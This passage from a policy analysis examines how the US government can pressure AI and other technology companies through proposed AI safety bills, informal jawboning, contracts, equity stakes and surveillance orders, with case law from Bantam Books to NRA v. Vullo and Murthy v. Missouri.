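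The full July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would leave considerable power with one political appointee, the secretary. The secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement. The secretary could also issue a provisional order without warning the developer, after explaining in writing why the danger left no time for a warning.

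The MONITOR Act would extend control furthest over ordinary releases, because developers would need approval even for models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The act could still help a company that officials dislike if it set clear criteria and let courts enforce them. Otherwise, an official could delay a critic's model by not approving it.

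Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would let the government see the most of what companies do, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let a federal testing center limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Its sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, the secretary could be deciding which models to halt for more than a year without any standards to judge them by.

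## Informal government pressure and the law on jawboning

A company that receives an export-control letter or a Defense Production Act order can challenge it in court. But officials can often get what they want through informal pressure, such as a phone call, which leaves no order to challenge. The First Amendment forbids this practice, known as jawboning, mainly when officials use threats to suppress or punish speech. Even then, the people who lose the most from it often cannot get a court to hear their case.

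### How an informal threat works

An official who jawbones a company usually has some power over it, such as a pending merger review or license application. The official asks for something and leaves the company to work out what might happen if it refuses. If the company agrees, the government doesn't have to issue an order, give reasons or hold a hearing. If the company refuses and the official later blocks its merger, the official can cite ordinary legal grounds for doing so.

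In 1971 the Justice Department was considering antitrust suits against the three national television networks, ABC, CBS and NBC. President Richard Nixon, who thought their coverage hostile, told his aide Charles Colson on a White House tape that if the threat of a suit would help more with the networks' programming than the suit itself, they should keep the threat. The Miller Center's log of another Nixon tape lists "Use of weapons against networks" among the topics. The department sued the networks in April 1972.

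A threat to sue loses much of its force once the government sues, because a network already in court has less to gain by pleasing the president. The suits also had a plausible legal basis in the networks' control over entertainment programs, so an outsider would have struggled to prove a political motive without the tapes.

A threat can work even when the company thinks the official is probably bluffing. Suppose complying with a request would cost a company $5 million, and the company sees a 5 percent chance that refusing would end a merger worth $400 million to it. Refusing has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company complies.

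In the earlier decision rule, jawboning lowers c, the cost of coercion to the state. An official who pressures a company without issuing an order rarely has to defend the pressure in court and may attract no publicity. Officials can therefore have reason to press a company for things that would never justify a formal dispute.

### From a Rhode Island book list to the NRA

The basic rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). A Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of publications it considered harmful to young people. In its notices, the commission mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and said that local police had the lists too. A police officer visited to see what the distributor had done in response. The distributor stopped circulating the publications, and their publishers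 sued.

The commission replied that it had only given advice, since it could not punish anyone itself. The Court sided with the publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and so had not complied voluntarily. The state had in effect censored the publications without banning them.

Lower courts have since applied the rule to other go-betweens. An Illinois sheriff who wanted to eliminate the adult section of Backpage, a classified-advertising website, threatened credit-card companies to get them to cut off payments to the site. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment barred him from making such threats. In a 1991 case about convenience stores that sold pornographic magazines, another appeals court doubted that officials violate anyone's rights when they criticize or embarrass a company without threatening it.

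The 2024 case applied the rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees the state's insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. One policy illegally covered intentional criminal acts. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

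According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the Lloyd's of London insurance market two weeks later. She raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later admitted breaking insurance law, paid fines totaling $13.3 million, and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programs, including lawful ones.

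All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her enforcement powers to punish its advocacy. The NRA had to show that people could reasonably understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress its speech.

The Court also treated an offer to overlook a company's violations the same as a threat to prosecute it, so an official cannot avoid First Amendment limits by presenting a threat as an offer of leniency.

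The NRA established a legal principle but won no damages from Vullo. On July 17, 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025) that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The distributor in *Bantam Books* handled publications, whereas Vullo had pressed insurers about insurance, and the judges held that the law did not clearly forbid pressure on business activity that is not itself speech. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on February 23, 2026, as SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records, almost eight years after the NRA sued.

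The immunity ruling should protect officials less in future, because the 2024 decision has made the law clearer. A court can also order an official to stop even if the official is immune from damages. An official who pressed banks or cloud companies to drop an AI developer because of its chief executive's speeches would be acting much as Vullo allegedly did, and the developer could ask for such an order.

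### The four factors in a sample phone call

Appeals courts generally use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's word choice and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor decides a case. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in *Vullo* that the factors are only guideposts, and that the Second Circuit erred partly by considering each allegation in isolation.

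In an invented example, a developer's chatbot gives users who ask independent estimates of civilian deaths in a US military operation. The developer has also applied to the Commerce Department for a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad. A senior official whose office is considering the application phones the chief executive, politely says that the estimates are wrong, asks the company to stop the model from giving them, and adds that the controversy is making the license harder to approve. That evening the chief executive emails the board that the company cannot risk losing the license, and engineers change the model.

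| Factor | What happened in the call | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | The official was polite and made a request | Persuasion |
| Regulatory authority | The official's office decides on the license | Coercion |
| Perceived threat | The chief executive linked the change to the license | Coercion |
| Adverse consequences | The official said approval was becoming harder | Coercion |

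A court would probably find coercion, since the official had direct power over the company and mentioned a decision unrelated to the estimates. The official's politeness would make little difference, because a threat need not be explicit. If a press officer with no role in licensing had instead called, sent the Pentagon's own figures and asked the company to reconsider, the court would probably find persuasion, even if the company then changed the model.

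Now suppose the Commerce official makes the same remark about the license but asks the company to drop its contractual ban on domestic surveillance. All four factors point the same way as before, but the company's First Amendment claim is weaker. As Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson explained in *Vullo*, coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law. The company would also have to show that the official was suppressing, compelling or punishing speech, and a ban on a type of use may not count as speech.

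The example is also unusually easy to prove. The best evidence is the chief executive's email, but it belongs to the company, and nobody else may ever see it.

### Who can sue

A company threatened by an official can sue, but it often has good reasons to comply instead. In the example, the same office would still decide on the license, and changing a few answers would be a small concession. Companies that carry or serve other people's speech also tend to care less about that speech than the speakers do. In the NRA case, the suit came from the NRA, not from Lockton, the company that administered the group's insurance. Lockton's chairman had privately told the NRA that his company was cutting ties to avoid losing its New York license.

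People harmed by a company's compliance with government pressure must first establish standing, which means showing that they have an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Supreme Court made this hard in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). During the COVID-19 pandemic, White House officials repeatedly pressed Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, to act against false claims about vaccines. One official complained to Facebook about its lack of transparency and wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House officials also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

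Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. A district judge found that several agencies had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms, and barred the agencies from urging or encouraging the removal of protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court reversed it 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

The majority required the plaintiffs to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it. General evidence of a pressure campaign was not enough. This was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Facebook, for example, expanded its rules on COVID-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also sometimes told the White House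 that posts it had flagged broke no rules.

The plaintiffs also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen again, because they wanted an injunction against future pressure. Jill Hines, a health care activist, came closest to linking restrictions on her posts to officials, but officials' most intense contacts with the platforms had largely ended by the time she sued in 2022. An injunction might not have helped her anyway, since Facebook was free to keep rules it had first adopted under pressure.

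*Murthy* and *Vullo* together leave a large gap in the remedies for government pressure. To get an injunction, a person has to show that more pressure is likely, which is difficult once officials have got what they wanted. A claim for damages over past pressure does not require this, but qualified immunity may block it. Federal officials have even more protection than a state official like Vullo, because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue them for damages under the Constitution for First Amendment retaliation.

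The Missouri plaintiffs eventually got a settlement from a new administration that agreed with them. The parties signed the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* in March 2026. For ten years, it bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening social media companies to make them suppress protected speech. The Louisiana Attorney General presents the decree as a victory and says the state can enforce it against the federal government.

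That power is narrow. The decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms, and it does not cover AI developers. It also does not bind the White House, whose officials had sent some of the most aggressive messages. If an agency breaks the agreement, it gets at least 15 business days to correct the problem, after which a court can do little more than order it to withdraw the offending statement.

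### Immigration apps and a late-night show

The same administration was soon defending its own demands to technology companies. Joshua Aaron, a developer in Texas, created ICEBlock, an iPhone app that let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove" the app, and Apple took it out of the App Store. Aaron sued Bondi and other officials that December (Axios, *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban*, 2025), but he did not sue Apple.

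Administration officials have said that the app endangers ICE agents, so Apple may have had its own reason to remove it. But Aaron's complaint says this was apparently the first time Apple had removed a US app at the government's demand (Michigan Public, 2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Aaron's legal team in March 2026. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026) opens with Bondi's announcement, which is stronger evidence than most people in Aaron's position have.

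The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, relying on *Murthy* to argue that Aaron has not separated the officials' criticism from Apple's independent reasons for moderating its store. Aaron also says that officials publicly threatened to prosecute him, and that he dropped plans for an Android version as a result. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* lists no ruling on the motion as of mid-November 2026, more than a year after the app disappeared.

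A similar case in Chicago has gone better for the plaintiffs. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group for reporting ICE sightings, and a company called Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for saving videos of ICE activity. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that Bondi and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had probably violated the First Amendment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, he reasoned that they had demanded the removals and hinted at prosecution if Facebook and Apple refused. Rosado and Kreisau could thus point to demands about their own group and app, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* mostly could not do.

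The resulting injunction, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, forbids "formal or informal" action to pressure Facebook into suppressing Rosado's group. It restrains only the government, so Facebook can still keep the group closed. In August the judge refused to dismiss the case, and in October the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

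Calvert (2026) points out in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* that President Trump had condemned this kind of pressure in an executive order on his first day back in office. The order accused the previous administration of using "substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies. Officials of both parties have faced this accusation, so a company cannot count on a change of government to end the practice.

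Broadcasters are more exposed to informal pressure than app stores because their stations need federal licenses. On September 17, 2025, Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), criticized remarks by the ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that the companies could take action on Kimmel or the FCC would have more work to do, and that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". That evening Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates and needed FCC approval for a merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's program. ABC then suspended it. After a public backlash, Kimmel returned to ABC within a week.

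On the four factors, Carr's remarks look more coercive than the sample call. The FCC regulates the stations, Carr mentioned consequences, and ABC acted within hours. Causation would be harder to prove, because ABC also had unhappy affiliates and advertisers to consider, and Carr later attributed the suspension to poor ratings. The companies under pressure had many other matters before the FCC. Viewers who missed the show would have had little chance of suing, because *Murthy* rejected a general right to sue over the loss of someone else's speech. Kimmel returned because of the backlash, sooner than a lawsuit could have reinstated him.

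### Purchasing decisions and speech by AI companies

The First Amendment leaves officials plenty of room to influence companies. They can condemn a company in public, tell it that it is wrong and urge it to change, provided they do not back this up with state power. They can also choose their suppliers, which gives them a lawful way to reward companies that agree with them.

Under *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a government may not deny someone a benefit on grounds that infringe freedom of speech, even if the person has no right to the benefit. An agency can reject an AI model because the developer's terms rule out a use the agency wants, but it cannot ordinarily end a contract to punish the developer's chief executive for criticizing the president. When a company has both refused a term and criticized the government, a court has to decide which of these explains the agency's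 decision. Courts disagreed on that question in Anthropic's case.

The legal position of a developer that withholds a service depends heavily on whether a model's answers and the company's usage rules count as speech. *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic by the free-speech group FIRE and joined by EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that they do. According to the brief, people at Anthropic chose the data and values that shape Claude's answers, so forcing the company to change those answers would resemble telling a newspaper what to print. The brief relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment can protect online platforms' choices about what to present. It also cites a March 2026 ruling in which a federal court in California applied First Amendment scrutiny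 to claims by xAI.

FIRE's argument is stronger for a model's answers than for rules about how customers use the model. A developer that trains its model not to write propaganda is deciding which words the model will produce. A contract that bars a customer from sorting surveillance records with the model restricts what the customer does, and companies limit how customers use ordinary products without expressing a message. FIRE replies that Anthropic's usage policy expresses the company's judgments about safety and rights. But almost any business decision expresses some judgment, so that reasoning would turn much commercial regulation into a First Amendment question.

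Public statements have a stronger claim to legal protection, since both courts in Anthropic's case treated the company's public advocacy as protected. A developer that explains its refusal publicly may therefore be better protected than one that refuses quietly, but it is also more likely to anger the officials involved.

### Whether the rules are too strict or too weak

One worry about tougher rules is that officials and companies would stop sharing information they both need. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms about foreign influence campaigns. Early in the pandemic, Facebook asked the CDC for reliable information about the virus, and platforms often asked the agency to check facts. The district judge's original order in the Missouri case barred officials from "encouraging" platforms to remove protected speech, which could have made them hesitate to answer some of those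 questions. *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, says the Supreme Court's ruling cleared the way for officials to tell platforms about misinformation campaigns that threaten public health and elections.

AI developers need this contact at least as much. If an intelligence agency learns that foreign hackers are using a model, it has to be able to call the developer and ask for the hackers' accounts to be closed that day. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may also want advice from officials who know about weapons or computer security, but those officials might say very little if they feared a lawsuit.

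Rules against threats need not prevent such calls. When CISA forwarded reports of election misinformation, it typically told platforms that their response would not affect how it treated them. The consent decree lets agencies share information and say that posts are wrong. Such a disclaimer is less convincing when the official who makes the request also decides on the company's licenses, so agencies could give the two jobs to different people.

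Critics of the current law think it protects far too little. Sperry (2024) concludes in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that the ruling made "backdoor censorship" much harder to challenge. The problem is worse where a few companies stand between speakers and their audience. In Besley and Prat's model of the press, a politician who wants to hide a scandal has to silence every outlet that knows about it. But an official only has to persuade Apple to remove an app to stop most new users from getting it on an iPhone, because they have no other practical way to install it.

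The test for causation also works poorly for large companies. They have long and detailed content rules, so the government can nearly always name one that might explain a removal, as it does in the ICEBlock case. An AI developer with a broad usage policy gives officials the same defense. For instance, a developer that has already promised to limit misinformation could say it removed the casualty estimates under that policy.

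Pressure on an AI developer is also harder to notice than pressure on a platform or an app store. Aaron knew his app was gone, and Rosado knew her group had been closed. If a developer quietly changes how its model answers questions about a war, no particular person loses a post or a product, and users see only the new answers. Even if users learned that an official had called the developer, they would have to persuade a court that they had a specific enough connection to the missing information to sue.

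The arguments for free contact and for stronger protection conflict less than they seem to, because outsiders could get better evidence of what officials asked for without limiting what officials may say. Congress could leave officials free to make requests but require agencies to record them and publish the records later, with exceptions for active investigations and intelligence sources. People who lost an app or an account could then check whether an official had asked for its removal. An official could still make an unrecorded call, but it would break the rules.

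The FRONTIER Act's rules on emergency orders would do little about informal pressure, because a developer that withdrew a model after a worrying phone call from a government official would have no order to contest.

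## Government stakes, subsidies and contracts as means of influence

A company that relies on the government for a contract, permit, export license or subsidy has reason to work out what officials want and do it before they ask. If it does, officials have made no threat for a court to examine. Since 2025 the US government has also taken shares and veto rights in private companies, and in 2026 it discussed taking shares in AI developers.

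### How a benefit becomes influence

Suppose an agency offers a developer a contract worth $20 million in profit. The developer wants to ban one use of its model. It values the ban at $5 million and estimates a 10 percent chance that it would lose the contract as a result. The expected loss is $2 million, so it adopts the ban.

The developer wins the contract anyway, then hires staff and leases computing power for the work. If the agency left now, the developer would lose another $100 million on those commitments. At renewal, the same 10 percent chance means an expected loss of $12 million, so the developer drops the ban, even though nobody in the government asked it to. After a few renewals, its managers may stop proposing such bans.

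Contracts alone probably give the government little of this influence over the largest developers. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while its annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion by May 2026. The contract was therefore about 0.2 percent of revenue. Licenses and permits matter more because they can affect what a company sells to everyone else, as the June export letter did.

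Economists have measured an exchange of benefits for compliance in Hungary, where the state is a major advertiser. In *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), Ádám Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs compared state advertising with coverage of corruption scandals. Because the state might advertise heavily in a friendly newspaper just to reach its readers, they looked at sudden changes in ownership and political ties, such as media owner Lajos Simicska's 2015 break with his longtime ally, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. An outlet's audience rarely changes as abruptly as its owner's political ties, so a sharp shift in advertising at such a moment points to favoritism.

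One study of state advertising found that connected outlets received large advertising favors and heavily favored the government in their coverage of corruption. Some owners would have supported the government without payment, so the study also used changes in coverage under the same owner to separate ideology from the exchange of favors, and found that both mattered. The estimates depend on the study's modeling assumptions, but they suggest that state advertising can change what outlets publish. It can also change who owns them, because it makes an outlet more profitable for an investor with government connections.

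### What different stakes allow a government to do

By June 2026 the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites. These stakes carry very different rights.

| Form | Financial right | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | A share of dividends and any rise in value | Votes in proportion to the holding |
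| Shares with voting limits | The same | Votes only as the agreement allows |
| Warrants | The right to buy shares later at a fixed price | None until the holder buys the shares, but they can make a decision expensive |
| Golden share | Often none | A veto over listed decisions, sometimes with a board seat |
| Revenue share | A percentage of sales | None directly |

The government acquired its stake in Intel in August 2025 by changing the terms of subsidies it had already promised. President Trump had recently portrayed Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as unfit for the job, according to AP's *Trump turns $11.1B in US government funds into a 10% stake*. Trump later said he had asked Tan to give the country 10 percent of Intel "for free" and that Tan had agreed (Quartz, 2026).

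Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that the company agreed to issue 433.3 million shares at a little over $20 each, below the market price of $24.80, in return for $8.9 billion in government payments. The Commerce Department must vote with Intel's board on directors and most other matters, so it has less say than an ordinary shareholder. But it can vote as it likes on any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, which would probably include a shareholder proposal to stop supplying the military.

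The government also received five-year warrants to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel's ownership of its chipmaking foundry business falls below 51 percent. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the government's main stake was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, which implies a share price of about $115. At that price, using the warrants would give the government shares worth about $23 billion more than it paid, at the expense of other shareholders. Intel therefore has a strong reason to keep its factories, even though no official can veto a sale.

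So far the government seems to have treated Intel mainly as an investment. Trump said in May that he should have asked for more and that the government could sell its shares gradually. In its filing, Intel warned that the government's interests might differ from those of other shareholders. It also warned that foreign governments might impose new restrictions on the company, which earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad.

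US Steel's golden share gives the government much more control. Trump required it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel now needs his consent to move its headquarters, change its name, close factories or send jobs abroad, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company's charter names Trump personally and gives the veto to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president, according to Spotlight PA (2025).

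The veto worked within three months, apparently without anyone formally using it. US Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that production would end in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive and said that Trump would use the golden share to stop the closure. US Steel reversed its decision within days (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*). The union had warned that Nippon Steel would close American plants, so here the veto protected workers who had little say in the sale.

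The golden share also comes with a board seat. S&P Global reported that the companies had described it as a seat for an independent director. Trump gave it to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated November 20. Shapiro keeps the seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

The government negotiated a cut of Nvidia's chip revenue from China without taking shares or a veto. In April 2025, the administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. That August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). In December, Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent cut.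 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and Nvidia had offered 15 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the payments were legally doubtful. In January 2026 the administration turned the cut into a 25 percent import tariff. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains that chips made in Taiwan now have to enter the United States before they go to China. The government earns $2.5 billion on every $10 billion of sales it had banned on security grounds, which gives it a financial reason to keep allowing them.

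Nvidia's need for a license also exposed it to a request unrelated to chips. In October 2025, while the H200 decision was pending, someone from the White House asked the company for $25 million toward Trump's new ballroom. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named, according to Huang's sworn account in Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). The approval came two months later. The timing does not prove the donation bought the license, and Trump still asked for half the proceeds. But Nvidia could hardly have treated the request as an ordinary appeal.

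Intel needed its subsidies, US Steel's buyer needed approval and Nvidia needed licenses, so all three gave the government something in return. Their strategic importance helps explain why officials wanted influence, but not why the companies agreed. Nvidia was probably the hardest to replace, which may have helped it bargain Trump down from 50 percent, but it still had to pay.

### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

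The idea of a government stake in AI developers came partly from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting summarized by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company, and that other developers might do the same. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*.

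The report came days after OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. Altman had raised the idea of a stake more than a year earlier, so it was probably not a response to that request. A company can want the government as a shareholder for its own reasons, such as the hope that officials will protect the government's investment.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a much larger stake. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), would give a public fund half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue. The bill covers chipmakers, data center operators and robotics firms as well as developers. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. For every share it issued later, including shares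 for employees, it would have to issue another to the fund. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work.

The bill would override company charters and give the fund half of each class of shares. At Anthropic, the fund would hold half the votes, and the share planned for the founders' company would fall from 50.1 percent to about 25 percent.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would pick the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profit.

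Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no cosponsors when he released the bill's text in June, and Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If not enacted, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Trump supported a smaller version of the idea. On June 5 he said that giving the public a stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", that people would like AI better if they shared in its success, and that he had spoken to all of the companies. In an interview published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing AI developers. Asked about taking shares in them, as the government had done with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company. A source had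 told Reuters in July that they had not discussed one, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Anthropic has not opposed public ownership in principle. The findings in Sanders's bill quote Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" and spread the wealth from AI more fairly. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a deal to give the government shares.

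### Arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the gains and be able to block harmful decisions. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That comes to about $350 billion a year. The source of this cash is unclear, because the bill does not require the fund to sell shares and some developers lose money. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

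In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership of both companies if they fail. They argue that the companies may never make lasting profits because leading models are expensive to train, soon outdated and easy to replace with cheaper ones. National laboratories would take over the companies' research under congressional oversight, and public utilities would run the models, which could serve users without advertising.

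Schneier and Sanders's proposal applies only to companies that investors have abandoned, so the government would not have to overpower a pivotal firm. The government might still lose the researchers, since the proposal would cut their pay to civil service levels. But researchers would have fewer other jobs to move to if the whole industry had collapsed.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He fears that a government could use AI it controls to rewrite history, carry out mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behavior. This objection applies more to a stake that gives officials control over the product than to a small nonvoting stake, and it also applies to influence through contracts and licenses.

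Adam Thierer objects to small stakes as well. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Ownership also gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost the government $6 billion. Corporate income tax already gives the government an interest in profits, but little reason to prefer one company to another. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit when OpenAI won customers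 from its rival. Equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce that problem, but officials would still have a reason to protect those developers from newcomers and free open-weight models.

Public ownership can aim to share the companies' gains or to control the companies, and these aims need different rights. A tax or a fund with non-voting shares could spread the gains without giving officials control, while a golden share gives them control but no part of the gains. Whether control is democratic depends on who exercises it. One man holds the veto at US Steel, whereas Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes and would be harder for a president to direct, though a president could go to court to challenge its members' protection from removal.

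A truly independent commission could support a developer that refused to help with domestic surveillance, but if the president controlled the commission, the same votes and board seats would make such a refusal very difficult.

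## Whether market power helps technology firms resist government demands

Many technology companies depend less on official favors than Intel or Nvidia do, but they hold their customers' messages or control what people can read, and governments want both. It is unclear whether a large market share helps such a company refuse government demands.

Under the **resistance hypothesis**, market power helps technology firms resist government demands. A large company can pay for years of litigation, get its side of a dispute into the news and hire engineers to build products that even the company cannot search. Under the **exposure hypothesis**, size makes a company easier to control. A large company has more sales, offices and employees for a government to threaten, and the government can reach the data or speech of most of the population with one order.

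Both effects can be real at once, so the question is which grows faster. A company is nearly always pivotal for its own customers' data, because nobody else holds them. The switching cost in the earlier decision rule is then very high, and the state coerces whenever

c < G + d

where c is the coercion cost, G is the value of what the company refuses, and d is the benefit of deterring other companies from refusing. Suppose d is zero and access to each million users is worth 1 to the state. If coercing a company with 10 million users costs 12, the state leaves it alone. A company with 100 million users has better lawyers, so coercing it costs 60, but the state gains 100 and goes ahead. Size would have protected the larger company only if coercing it had cost more than 100.

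### Companies as surveillance intermediaries

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made the best-known case for the resistance hypothesis in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). The title refers to companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which dominate digital communications and data storage and whose cooperation the government relies on for surveillance. He argues that these companies constrain the police and intelligence agencies, and that scholars had overlooked this.

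In his account, technology firms resist by ending voluntary help, doing only what a valid order requires and challenging doubtful orders in court. They also design products that make surveillance harder, for example by encrypting data, and campaign for legal limits. Minimal compliance matters because an official who could once get records with a friendly call to a telephone company now has to obtain an order, which often means persuading a judge.

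Only some of these methods depend on size. Litigation is expensive, and a campaign works better if millions of people use the product, but a small company can use the same encryption as a large one.

### Yahoo's secret challenge

In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to help it collect the communications of people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, arguing that the program violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, rejected that argument, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*.

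Yahoo appealed. The government then asked the court to threaten it with fines of $250,000 a day, doubling each week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). Yahoo began handing over data and later lost the appeal as well.

At that rate, the first week would have cost Yahoo $1.75 million and the first four weeks about $26 million. Twelve weeks would have cost about $7.2 billion, roughly the company's revenue for all of 2008. No company can afford a penalty that doubles every week for long, so Yahoo could not rely on its wealth to hold out until its appeal was finished. It could not seek public support either, because the case was secret. Most of the court documents were released only in September 2014, after Yahoo had fought to make them public.

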